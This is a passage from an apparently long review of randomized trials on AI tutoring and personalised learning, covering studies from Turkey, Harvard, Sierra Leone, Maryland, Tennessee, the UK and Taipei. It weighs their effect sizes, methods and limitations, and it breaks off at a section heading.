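Aston and colleagues suggest that adaptive teaching, quick feedback, individualised work and game-like lessons may all have helped, and that the program may be especially good at finding gaps in poorer pupils' knowledge. The trial could not test this explanation. Schools were asked to have pupils use the program for 45 to 60 minutes a week on top of their usual mathematics lessons, so the pupils who used it also did more mathematics. One might expect about a month's extra progress from that much additional practice of any decent kind.

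According to The Hechinger Report, the main weakness of the older systems was that many students did not want to use them. Developers of AI tutors hoped conversation would solve this problem.

### Chatbots that give answers

Conversational tutors also let students ask for the answer, and Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions in late 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised it and sat an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three ways of practising. One group had only notes and textbooks. Another had a chat window with GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a guarded version of GPT-4, whose prompt contained the correct solution to each problem,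 the mistakes students commonly make on it, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

During practice, grades were 48% higher with ordinary GPT-4 than with notes and textbooks, and 127% higher with the guarded version. On the exam, students who had practised with ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had used notes and textbooks, and didn't realise they had learned less. Students who had practised with the guarded version scored about the same as the notes-and-textbooks group.

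The guarded tutor's advantage came from information about the exercise. It used the same solution and list of common mistakes for everyone who worked on a given problem, and it had no record of the individual student. This brief information from teachers was enough to prevent the harm. Although the guarded tutor more than doubled students' practice grades, they learned no more than they would have with a textbook.

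More recent studies have found the same harm in other settings. A November 2026 evidence review for Stanford University by Walker, Fesler and colleagues describes an experiment in which AI helped Brazilian undergraduates finish a presentation faster but lowered their scores on a surprise test of the concepts. In a Canadian study, beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but understood little of the code. Another study found that after ChatGPT's release, students on an American mathematics platform began to spend less time on problems they could paste into a chatbot than on problems built around graphs. They also did worse on the kind of problem they could have pasted when they took supervised tests, where it was harder to use AI.

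But unrestricted access does not always do harm. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for a paid exam to a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor that became available only after some independent reading, or a textbook with an AI tutor available throughout. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD compared with the textbook alone, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first. The result probably differs from the Turkish one partly because students reading a chapter have questions about it but no worksheet for a chatbot to complete, whereas the Turkish students could hand over the practice that was supposed to teach them.

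Looking across studies, Walker and colleagues similarly suggest that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. In one of their sources, American college students who used chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on a later test without AI. In an exploratory analysis from the same research, students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better essays while they had it, but lost this advantage when they next wrote alone.

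The design of the chatbot can also affect how much work students do. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, ran a trial with 2,440 secondary students. Students offered a chatbot tailored to the curriculum were 9.7 percentage points more likely to complete their module, and students offered a generic chatbot were 5.0 points less likely. Being offered the tailored chatbot raised immediate test scores by 0.06 SD. Here too, the chatbot was tailored to the course and not to the student.

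### AI tutors compared with good teaching

Later trials have mostly tested tutors designed for teaching. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result, from a Harvard physics course in which 194 students took two lessons, a week apart. For one lesson, half the students worked through problems in groups in class with instructors helping them, which usually works better than lectures. The other half studied the same material at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped methods for the other lesson.

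Students took a test right after each lesson. Those who used the AI tutor gained more than twice as much as those taught in class, and the typical student needed 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with an hour of class. The instructors wrote the sequence of questions in advance and put worked solutions in the prompt, so the model did not have to plan the lesson or solve the physics. Students could go at their own speed and ask as many questions as they liked, which is a form of adaptation that needs no learner profile. The result covers two lessons at a highly selective university, and nobody retested the students at the end of term to see how much of the gain lasted.

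Google's trial in Sierra Leone took place in much more ordinary conditions. According to Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 48 mathematics classrooms at 12 government-supported schools. Half the classrooms in each school and grade used Guided Learning, Gemini's tutoring mode, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, and the other half kept their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups had the same one-day training. In the Gemini lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it on a shared device, and the class then discussed it. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

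Assignment to Guided Learning raised scores by 0.258 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. The interval is wide because the researchers randomised 48 classrooms, not 1,763 individual students. Google converts the gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. This implies that students in low- and middle-income countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD in a year, so even a moderate effect converts into a large amount of schooling. Take-up was unusually high. Teachers ran the sessions in class time, and 69% of students got at least the 12 hours the researchers had asked for.

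The students who started strongest gained the most. The program's effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD in a student's first test score. By that estimate, a student 1 SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD, and a student 1 SD below it gained about 0.06 SD. The program therefore widened the gap between strong and weak students. Google's team acknowledges this and suggests motivation, digital skills and reading ability as likely barriers. A tutor that adapted well to each student's prior knowledge should, if anything, have produced more even results. But Gemini was usually working with two students at once through one device, so it could hardly adapt to either.

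In the summer of 2026, the recruitment company Handshake ran a trial of 13 AI tutors. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) recruited 2,383 paid participants, mostly students aged 18 to 23, to prepare for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. Each took a 27-question practice test in mathematics or verbal reasoning and spent five minutes reviewing their mistakes. They then spent an hour on a video call with a human tutor, in a typed conversation with one of the AI tutors, or watching videos unrelated to the GRE. Finally, they took another test. Former GRE question writers wrote both tests, and none of the tutors saw the questions in the second.

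Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than students who watched videos, or between 1.5 and 2 more correct answers out of 27. The difference between AI and human tutors was 0.58 points in favour of the humans, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points in favour of the humans to 1.03 in favour of the AI. This met the criterion Northcutt and colleagues had set for equivalence, which was that the whole interval lie within 4.09 points of zero. Equivalence held for mathematics alone but not for verbal reasoning alone. Because students who share a tutor are not independent of one another, the equivalence test has fewer than two degrees of freedom, which is very few for drawing a precise conclusion about human tutors in general.

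The difference in cost is more certain. The cheapest model, Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents per session, compared with $75 for an hour of human tutoring. It was one of six models that individually matched the human tutors, although expert tutors had much preferred other models' lesson plans. Some models that did poorly in these comparisons still taught as well as a human, and Northcutt and colleagues suspect this is because they reply faster. In the mathematics sessions, faster replies were associated with more messages from students, which were associated with more correct practice, which in turn was associated with larger gains.

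Every tutor in StudentBench, human or AI, received a list of the student's mistakes on the first test, which is a small learner profile. No group had a tutor without that list, and none practised GRE problems alone. As Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge, the trial can't separate the benefit of talking to a tutor from that of an hour of practice.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) describes an English trial of Medly, a tutor for GCSE science, the exams that students take at 16. Medly finds weak areas, adjusts the difficulty and marks written answers. For four weeks, half the students used it for about 30 minutes a week, while the other half spent the same time revising the same topic alone with any other materials they liked. On a 35-mark test, the Medly group averaged 13.95 and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 SD. However,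 the test was short and written to match the topic. Of the 929 students who started, 285 never took it (33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group), so the two groups may no longer have been alike by the end.

### The Maryland trial

The most discouraging result for AI tutors comes from a University of Maryland trial, reported by Liu, Sweet and colleagues in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The trial ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The researchers paired instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose one of each pair to add the university's Virtual Study Assistant to the course website. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered questions by searching materials the instructor had selected.

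Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Across all the courses they were 0.29 SD lower, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Students' participation on the course website, such as discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

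These effects are very large for a tool that few students used. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in the critique *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it once. It is not believable that those users account for the whole drop in grades, because each would have had to lose roughly 2 to 2.5 SD, the difference between an average student and one near the bottom of the class. The University of Maryland's own summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, adds that the losses also appeared among students who had access but didn't use it.

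So either the assistant affected people who never opened it or something else lowered the grades. Liu and colleagues note that the students had other AI tools. An official assistant on the course page might, for example, have made students more willing to use ChatGPT for coursework. The gap could also be due to chance. The trial compared 15 instructors with 15 others, and the instructors set the grades and decided how many online activities a course had. A few strict graders in one group, or a few who set fewer quizzes, could produce a gap unrelated to AI.

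The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring, because the assistant gave direct answers by default and, according to Bartanen, only two instructors ended the term with the tutoring mode switched on. Almost three quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. The provost, Jennifer King Rice, a co-author of the paper, told *Inside Higher Ed* that the study had no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*), and the university has held back a wider release. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares the trial with another of Liu's studies, in which greater use of a mathematics tutor called Goblins was associated with higher scores among middle schoolers, but that study did not assign students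 at random.

### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest experiment on an AI tutor in public schools. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The students were below grade level in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, a website with exercises and videos, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial work.

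Khan Academy used each student's latest score on MAP, a standardised test that the district gives three times a year, to choose exercises at the student's level in four areas of mathematics. Khanmigo, a chat window beside the exercise, gave hints and asked questions, and was set up not to give answers. In 14 of the 18 schools, the control grades used other practice software for at least some sessions, often an adaptive program called Waggle.

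Students assigned to Khanmigo scored 0.062 SD higher per school year on the MAP test, averaged over both years. The estimate was 0.020 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.084 SD in the second. The difference between the years could easily be chance, but students also practised more in the second year, averaging about 11 hours compared with 6. The researchers found no sign that the program worked better for some kinds of students than for others, though they could have missed moderate differences. They are still waiting for results from the state's own test, which is not connected to Khan Academy's placement system and will show whether the gains carry over.

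For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low also had a record of every message that 563 students sent to Khanmigo. Of these students, 96% tried it at least once. But the median student sent a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, when a tutor ought to be most useful. The messages break down as follows.

| What the student sent | Share of messages |
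|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions, such as a number | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off the subject, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers are hard to interpret, because a tutor that asks short questions will get short answers. But few students explained a step or asked about something they did not understand. One refused to try again because the exercise was already marked wrong. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed the program so that the chat window opened by itself, but students' use of it did not change detectably.

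Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains came mostly from practice on Khan Academy, and three of their findings support this. The gain per hour on the platform was about 0.007 SD, which falls between the average of about 0.005 SD that earlier research found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor and the 0.009 SD it found in the classrooms that used it best. Within the Khanmigo grades, students who mastered more skills each week scored higher at the end of term, but once the researchers took mastery into account, the number of chats made no difference. Students also did not chat much. Khanmigo may still have contributed, because every student who got the tutor also got the exercises. A separate experiment with one class in the same district varied access to an AI tutor during practice. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a test a week later was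 small and uncertain. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, reports that the most encouraging results on the later test came when the AI help was part of mastery practice.

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, argues in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the figure to remember is 0.14 SD, and that 0.06 and 0.08 understate the result. The 0.14 comes from Oreopoulos and Low's own paper. Students left the remedial sessions when their scores improved, and by spring 2026 about 40% of the students in the study were no longer attending, but the researchers kept them in the comparison. To estimate the effect of a full year of taking part, they divided the second-year effect of 0.084 SD by the share of the time that students attended, about 0.6, which gives 0.14. This estimate assumes that students got no benefit from the program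 after they left, and it is too high if they did.

Khan describes the 0.14 as the gain among students who stayed for the whole second year, a comparison Oreopoulos and Low deliberately avoided. Students leave the remedial sessions when they improve, so those who remain in the Khanmigo grades are disproportionately the ones the program did not help. Among the remaining students, those in the Khanmigo grades had started the term 0.09 SD behind those in the control grades, although the full groups had been balanced. Khan's stronger point is that most of the control grades were using other software, so the 0.06 SD is a gain over other software rather than over no software. But a school district's students would also leave remedial sessions when they improved, so 0.06 to 0.08 SD is the better forecast of what a district would get.

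Neither figure measures the effect of the AI tutor, and Khan does not claim otherwise. He agrees that students seldom used Khanmigo, and says that Khan Academy has rebuilt its classroom product so that the tutor takes part in practice automatically. The new version reached school districts after the trial ended. The old version cost about $15 per student per year, which was still cheap for what it achieved.

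### Counting and pooling the trials

Good trials are still scarce but becoming more common. By their November update, Stanford's reviewers had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which 52 had strong causal evidence, up from 20 in March. Of the 32 added to that group since March, 28 tested tools for students. Only five of those 28 studies were done in American schools, and most of the rest were in universities. A few followed students for several days or a week after the lesson and found that gains had lasted, but none has yet shown whether they last longer.

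Walker and colleagues also found that products built for education did not always do better than general-purpose chatbots, and that students often reported a better experience with AI even when they had not learned more.

Researchers have tried to combine such studies into a single figure, with mixed results. The most widely quoted attempt, a meta-analysis of 51 studies of ChatGPT by Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan, appeared in May 2025 and put the average gain in learning performance at 0.87 SD. The journal, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, retracted it on 22 April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to Government Technology. A critic quoted in 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* called it "substandard research"; the journal is separate from *Nature* but has the same publisher. The 0.87 figure may still appear in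 policy documents and sales brochures, but it is no longer reliable evidence.

Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues also argue in *ChatGPT in Education* (2025) that many of the studies behind such averages don't explain what students did with ChatGPT or what the control group did instead. They add that some studies measure the quality of work that students produced with AI's help. A better essay written with ChatGPT doesn't show that the student has become a better writer. In the Turkish trial, for example, practice grades rose but exam grades fell.

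Estimates from more careful reviews are lower and vary a good deal. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, analyses the two outcomes separately. It reports a small pooled effect on learning, between 0.06 and 0.21 SD depending on which single study the researchers left out. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI in mathematics learning that is updated as new trials come out, puts the effect at 0.50 SD after adjusting for the possibility that disappointing studies go unpublished. Plausible values range from 0.00 to 0.72 SD, and the estimate has fallen by 0.05 SD since the previous version. These averages combine tutors that withhold answers with chatbots that give them, and studies with different kinds of control group, so they do not predict the effect of any particular tutor.

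### Why a better score does not show that adapting works

In a trial that compares a whole tutoring system with ordinary teaching, the learner profile may account for very little of the gain. For example, students in ordinary lessons might average 50 on a test. Extra practice might raise the average to 54, adding quick feedback might raise it to 57, and also choosing problems from each student's profile might raise it to 58. The developer could truthfully say that a personalised tutor raised scores by 8 points, though the profile added only one. If the profile did nothing, the trial would still find a gain of 7 points, and a school couldn't tell from the overall result whether the profile had helped.

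Some of the tutors with good results used little or no learner profiling. The Harvard tutor followed one lesson plan for everybody, and in Sierra Leone the students shared their conversations with Gemini. Maths-Whizz and Khan Academy both chose work to suit each student's measured level, and their gains were the smallest of the successful trials. These results don't show that profiles are unhelpful, because the tests differed as much as the tutors. Students using Maths-Whizz and Khan Academy took standardised tests, on which the older systems also had small effects, while the Harvard students took a short test on the lesson they had just finished.

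Whole-system trials can also hide a benefit of adapting to the student. In Tennessee, many control students were using Waggle or another adaptive program, so both groups had some personalisation, and similar benefits in each group would cancel out. The trial is then comparing two products, each with its own exercises, rewards and time on task, rather than one product with ordinary lessons.

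## Experiments that change only the personalisation

Few researchers have isolated the effect of personalisation in an AI tutor by holding everything else fixed. Three experiments published in 2026 come closest. A team led from the University of Pennsylvania varied how a program picked practice problems for high school students in Taipei, who learned more when it adapted to them. Eedi and Google DeepMind varied how much of a student's history they put in the tutor's prompt, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University varied the feedback that adults got after a wrong answer. In these two experiments the extra personal information made no detectable difference, though a conversation with a tutor did help students with the questions that came right after it.

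### Putting a student's history in the prompt

Eedi and Google DeepMind began with a small trial in May and June 2025, which they describe in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. It involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform stepped in with help. Some students, chosen at random, got a written hint matched to their mistake. The rest went into a typed conversation, and each time the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and a supervised AI tutor. Students then tried the same question again, and those who still got it wrong had two attempts at a new question on the same topic. The shares of right answers were:

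| | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI tutor | Pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Any attempt after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25.0% |

The bottom row is the best evidence of learning, because students were facing a new topic that no tutor had yet helped them with. There, the AI tutor led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true difference, ran from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the lead could still have been small or zero.

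The 74 credited the AI tutor's success in this trial partly to "individual-level data on a student's proficiency". But every AI session had that data, so the trial could not show whether the data helped. It compared a conversation against a hint, and an AI tutor against a human one.

The human supervisors also did some personalising. They sent 74.4% of the AI's 3,617 draft messages unchanged, and a later review of the messages they had edited found only five factual errors. Of their edits, 19.5% changed the tone and 44.3% changed the pace, often because a student who had found the answer wanted to move on while the model kept asking for reasons. The prompt contained nothing about a student's patience, so the supervisors had to judge it from the conversation.

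The 2026 trial tested the profile directly. Eedi Labs registered a plan for about 1,200 students in Years 8 to 10, at ten UK schools. Each student would get one kind of help for the whole trial, chosen at random:

- Eedi's standard remediation, which consists of videos and practice questions aimed at the student's misconception;
- a typed conversation with an expert human tutor;
- a supervised AI tutor whose prompt covered only the student's current question and misconception;
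- the same supervised AI tutor with the student's history added to the prompt.

Human tutors switched between the groups from day to day, so that an unusually good tutor would not benefit one group more than another.

The 74 reports results for 1,179 students who practised on the platform for one lesson a week, about 30 to 35 minutes, with a teacher in the room. The trial lasted ten weeks. After help with a wrong answer, students in the three tutored groups got 56% to 58% of similar follow-up questions right, compared with 43% after standard remediation. Having a conversation therefore made a difference of 13 to 15 points. Both AI groups fell within the 56% to 58% range, so adding the student's history made a small difference at most. The AI tutor no longer had a lead over the human tutors, which is consistent with the wide interval from 2025.

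The main outcome was Star Maths, a standardised test that 916 students took both before and after the ten weeks. Students with AI tutors scored about the same as those who had standard remediation. Those with human tutors scored slightly lower than both groups, probably because they covered less material in more depth. The added history made no difference to these scores either.

Star Maths was unlikely to show a small benefit from the history even if there was one. Eedi Labs had planned the trial around the comparison between the two AI groups. Assuming 1,200 students, it calculated that the trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, was 58.6% for an effect of 0.1 SD and 99.2% for 0.2 SD. With 916 students, a rough calculation puts the power for 0.1 SD a little below 50%, and a measured difference of zero would be consistent with a true difference anywhere between about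 −0.1 and +0.1 SD.

An effect as large as 0.1 SD was also unlikely. Ten lessons add up to five or six hours of practice. In the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, an hour on the platform corresponded to a gain of about 0.007 SD, and at that rate all the practice in Eedi's trial would produce a gain of about 0.04 SD. The history would have had to add more than twice as much as the practice itself for the trial to have an even chance of detecting the history's effect. The follow-up questions are better evidence, although they show only what students could do right after being helped.

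Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, thinks the history was probably unnecessary because the AI already had the misconception behind each wrong answer. The model may also have made little use of the history, as happens in some LLM tutors. Or the human supervisors may have made the messages to the two groups more alike, by adding patience and a suitable tone whether or not the prompt described the student's habits. Eedi could check these last two explanations by comparing the model's unedited drafts with and without the history.

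The flat average on Star Maths may hide a difference between girls and boys. Girls who had either kind of tutor did slightly better than girls who had standard remediation, while tutored boys did worse than other boys, especially with human tutors. If the pattern is real, it is a crossover interaction, in which conversation works better for girls and videos and practice work better for boys. The researchers rightly call it tentative, because the trial was too small to detect modest effects even across all the students. They suggest that some boys may feel singled out as failures when every mistake pulls them into a conversation. If so, letting any student postpone the conversation might help. Putting gender in the profile and assigning help accordingly would be a mistake, because a small difference between averages is a poor guide to what will help a particular boy or girl.

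In September 2026 Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI talks to them directly and humans step in only when a conversation goes wrong. That removes the human editing, one possible reason for the lack of difference. A registration from July, *Bridging the Gap*, describes a trial with low-income middle school students that compares AI dialogue with Eedi's videos and practice questions. Eedi's platform chooses content based on the student's likely misconceptions in both conditions, so this trial will measure the effect of dialogue, not of the profile.

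### Choosing the next problem

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Taipei that personalised the choice of practice problems. Students from ten high schools took a five-month, ten-module Python programming course. They all had the same video lectures, the same bank of 40 problems per module and the same GPT-4o chatbot, which was instructed not to give answers away. Homework was usually 15 problems per module. A random half of the students got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each new problem from four levels. Both groups had to do at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in every module.

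Chung and colleagues estimated students' mastery by counting their attempts. Some students resubmit after every tiny change, so an LLM read each student's series of submissions and counted only those that changed the program's logic, such as adding a missing check, and not those that only tidied the spacing. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which counts only first answers, would not have worked well because beginners' code almost never runs correctly the first time, often because of a missing bracket, so the estimate of mastery would never rise. Counting whether students eventually solved the problem would not have helped either, since the platform made them keep trying until they did.

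The program models each student with a learning curve, which shows how many serious attempts the student needs per problem as the module goes on. The curve's three parameters are the number of attempts needed at the start, the speed at which that number falls, and the level at which it settles. Unlike knowledge tracing, this model allows for degrees of skill. It also distinguishes a student who is slow to improve from one who will never become very skilled.

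Nobody can observe the curve directly, so the program keeps a collection of possible curves, drawn from students in an earlier pilot, and gives each a probability. This method is called a particle filter, and each curve is a particle. After every problem, the program raises the probability of the curves that predicted the student's result well and lowers that of the others. A made-up example starts with three equally likely curves. The student needs five serious attempts on the first problem and two on the second.

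| Possible curve | Attempts it predicts, first problem | Probability after five attempts | Attempts it predicts, second problem | Probability after two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Average learner | 4 | 0.44 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Slow learner | 6 | 0.46 | 5.5 | 0.18 |

The new probabilities come from Bayes' theorem. For each curve, the program uses the Poisson distribution (a standard formula for counts) to calculate the chance of five attempts when the curve predicts 2, 4 or 6. It multiplies that chance by the curve's old probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After the first problem, the student looked average or slow. After the second, an average learner was by far the most likely. The real program used far more curves and also considered how the student talked to the chatbot, because asking what a line of code does is a better sign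 than asking for the answer. Its starting probabilities came from a model that was trained on the pilot data and used a survey of the students and their work in earlier modules.

The program then plans ahead. With four levels of difficulty and 15 problems there are more than a billion possible sequences, too many to check, so it samples a large number of shorter ones and simulates how the student's curve would develop under each. It sets the first problem from the sequence with the best result, and makes a new plan after the student has done that problem. Engineers call this model predictive control.

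Chung and colleagues wrote the simulation's formula for improvement by hand to fit patterns in the pilot data, and they assumed that harder problems teach more. They say that the pilot data were limited and that they made many design decisions by intuition. The trial is therefore a better test of the algorithm than the simulation.

Students took a written exam in person without devices, and outside graders marked it. Students given personalised problems scored 0.150 SD higher (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). Chung and colleagues convert this into six to nine months of schooling by assuming that students normally gain 0.2 to 0.3 SD in a year. That rate comes from other tests in other subjects, and Angel Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

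The result covers 770 of the 1,047 students who joined. Chung and colleagues excluded the rest, about a quarter, either under preregistered criteria such as dropping out or cheating, or because the students' work was not comparable with the standard program. They found no significant difference in how many students the two groups lost. But the students who left each group could still differ, for example if the personalised problems persuaded some weaker students to stay. They call their analysis intention-to-treat, but it omits the students who gave up. If every excluded student had gained nothing, the average gain among all 1,047 would be about 0.11 SD.

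The benefit seems to have gone to beginners. Students who described themselves as new to Python, 53% of the sample, gained 0.215 SD, while those with some experience gained 0.008 SD. Students at less selective schools also gained more than those at selective ones (0.173 SD compared with 0.039 SD). Both differences are uncertain. The gap between beginners and experienced students is about 0.21 SD, but the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.14, so chance could easily have produced it. The personalised sequence did not harm the experienced students, so a school could give it to everybody.

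Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to engagement. The two groups completed almost the same number of problems, but students with personalised problems spent about three minutes longer on each. According to The Hechinger Report, they practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less in the other group. An LLM that scored the conversations also rated the personalised group's questions to the chatbot as more productive.

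To test the explanation, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate factor, such as practice time, and a part that doesn't. The first part is the extra practice time the treatment causes, multiplied by the gain in score associated with each extra hour. By this calculation, practice time accounted for 0.185 SD and left a direct effect of −0.030 SD, which is close to zero. A separate calculation attributed 0.149 SD to the number of attempts and left a direct effect of 0.003 SD. The two results overlap because students who try more often also spend longer, so adding them would count part of the effect twice.

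The estimated gain per hour of practice is the weak point, because the researchers randomised the problem sequence and not the practice time. Diligent students both practise longer and do better in exams for other reasons, so comparing students by practice time can overstate the value of an extra hour. Suppose personalised problems lead to five more hours of practice, and students who practise an hour longer score 0.03 SD higher. Time then seems to explain the whole gain of 0.15 SD. If an extra hour really adds only 0.01 SD, time explains 0.05 SD and the other 0.10 SD must have come from something else, such as problems of a more suitable difficulty. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their sensitivity analysis a moderate amount of such hidden influence was enough to make the effect of engagement disappear.

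The students with personalised problems also got harder problems on average, which might explain both their longer hours and their better scores. Chung and colleagues argue against this using their pilot, in which they assigned difficulty at random. Harder problems had no significant effect on exam scores in the pilot, and seemed to help only students who already knew some Python. But the pilot analysis covers 28 students, too few to rule much out.

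Earlier attempts to automate problem sequencing have a similar record. *Where's the Reward?* (2019), a review by Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill, found that more than half of the experiments showed a significant gain over a simpler way of ordering the material. Automated sequencing worked best when researchers constrained the algorithm with theories from psychology, as the Taipei team did by building in a learning curve. Chung and colleagues are more critical of the earlier experiments, and say that most changed several things at once or used a weak comparison group.

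### Explaining a student's own mistake

An LLM can now explain a learner's particular error on the spot, as a human tutor can. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested whether this is worth doing.

They recruited 400 American adults online who could not set up a simple equation for a fence along a river. The participants practised on three harder fence problems. In one, a homeowner has 1,600 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, with two more fences inside it running parallel to the sides of length x. There are four fences of length x and two of length y, so the answer is 4x + 2y = 1600. Someone who forgets the inner fences writes 2x + 2y = 1600. After each attempt, participants got one of four kinds of feedback, chosen at random for the whole session:

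- the correct equation, next to their own;
- the correct equation with a diagram and a written explanation, the same for everyone;
- the same diagram and explanation and, if their answer was wrong, two or three sentences from an LLM about their own error;
- a conversation with an LLM that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions, a style known as Socratic tutoring.

In the example, the general explanation would say why there are four fences of length x, and the personalised one would add that the participant had left out the two inside the yard.

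Asher and colleagues found no evidence that the personalised explanations worked better than the general one, and neither reliably beat seeing the correct equation. Participants who had Socratic tutoring scored 0.24 SD higher than those who got explanations on test questions like those in the practice, and they corrected 64% of their errors during the conversation. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating, although it took nearly twice as long. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that the conversation would take longer and teach no more.

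The Socratic tutor had no learner profile. Its prompt contained the problem, the correct equation and the general explanation, and it adapted only to what participants typed. It started automatically after each attempt, so participants didn't have to ask for help. Asher and colleagues contrast this with chatbots such as Khanmigo, which mostly relied on students to start the conversation, and students seldom did.

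The finding about explanations is weaker than the finding about conversation. Each participant saw at most three personalised explanations and took the test at the end of a session of about 20 minutes. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is up to 0.28 SD, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, though it suggests that any benefit isn't large. A person who sees 2x + 2y = 1600 beside 4x + 2y = 1600 can often work out what went wrong, and may learn more from doing so than from reading an explanation.

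### Stories and characters that match the student

Tutors can also adapt to things that have little to do with skill, commonly by rewriting word problems around a student's interests. Candace Walkington tested this in *Using Adaptive Learning Technologies to Personalize Instruction to Student Interests* (2013), with 145 ninth-graders using the Cognitive Tutor for algebra. For one unit, half of them got the usual word problems and half got problems with the same mathematics set in their own interests, such as sport, music or films. The personalised group solved the problems faster and more accurately. The gain was largest for students who had been struggling, and for the skill of turning a story into an equation. When the students later worked on ordinary problems, the personalised group was still better at writing equations.

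This is one of the more encouraging results for learner profiles, because both groups did the same mathematics and the benefit lasted after the personalisation ended. But no group got lively stories matched to someone else's interests, so some of the gain may have come from better stories rather than from the match to each student's interests. An LLM can now write both kinds of story in seconds, so the missing comparison would be easy to run.

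Developers can also change the character that teaches, known as a pedagogical agent. Adding an agent to a lesson produces a small learning gain. *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (2013), by Noah Schroeder, Olusola Adesope and Rachel Barouch Gilbert, pooled 43 studies with 3,088 participants and found a gain of 0.19 SD. A later meta-analysis by Juan Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2021) found 0.20 SD. Both averages compare lessons with and without an agent, so they don't show whether matching the agent to the learner helps.

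The argument for matching a tutor's appearance to the student's is that people tend to like and trust others who resemble them. Roxana Moreno and Terri Flowerday tested this in 2006 with a science program whose agents differed in gender and ethnicity. Some students chose their agent and others got one at random. Students of colour more often picked an agent of their own ethnicity, but working with one did not raise their scores. As with learning styles, students' preferences were a poor guide to what would help them. There is therefore little reason to store a student's ethnicity to choose the tutor's face, and letting students pick their own requires no such label.

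### Why some changes helped and others did not

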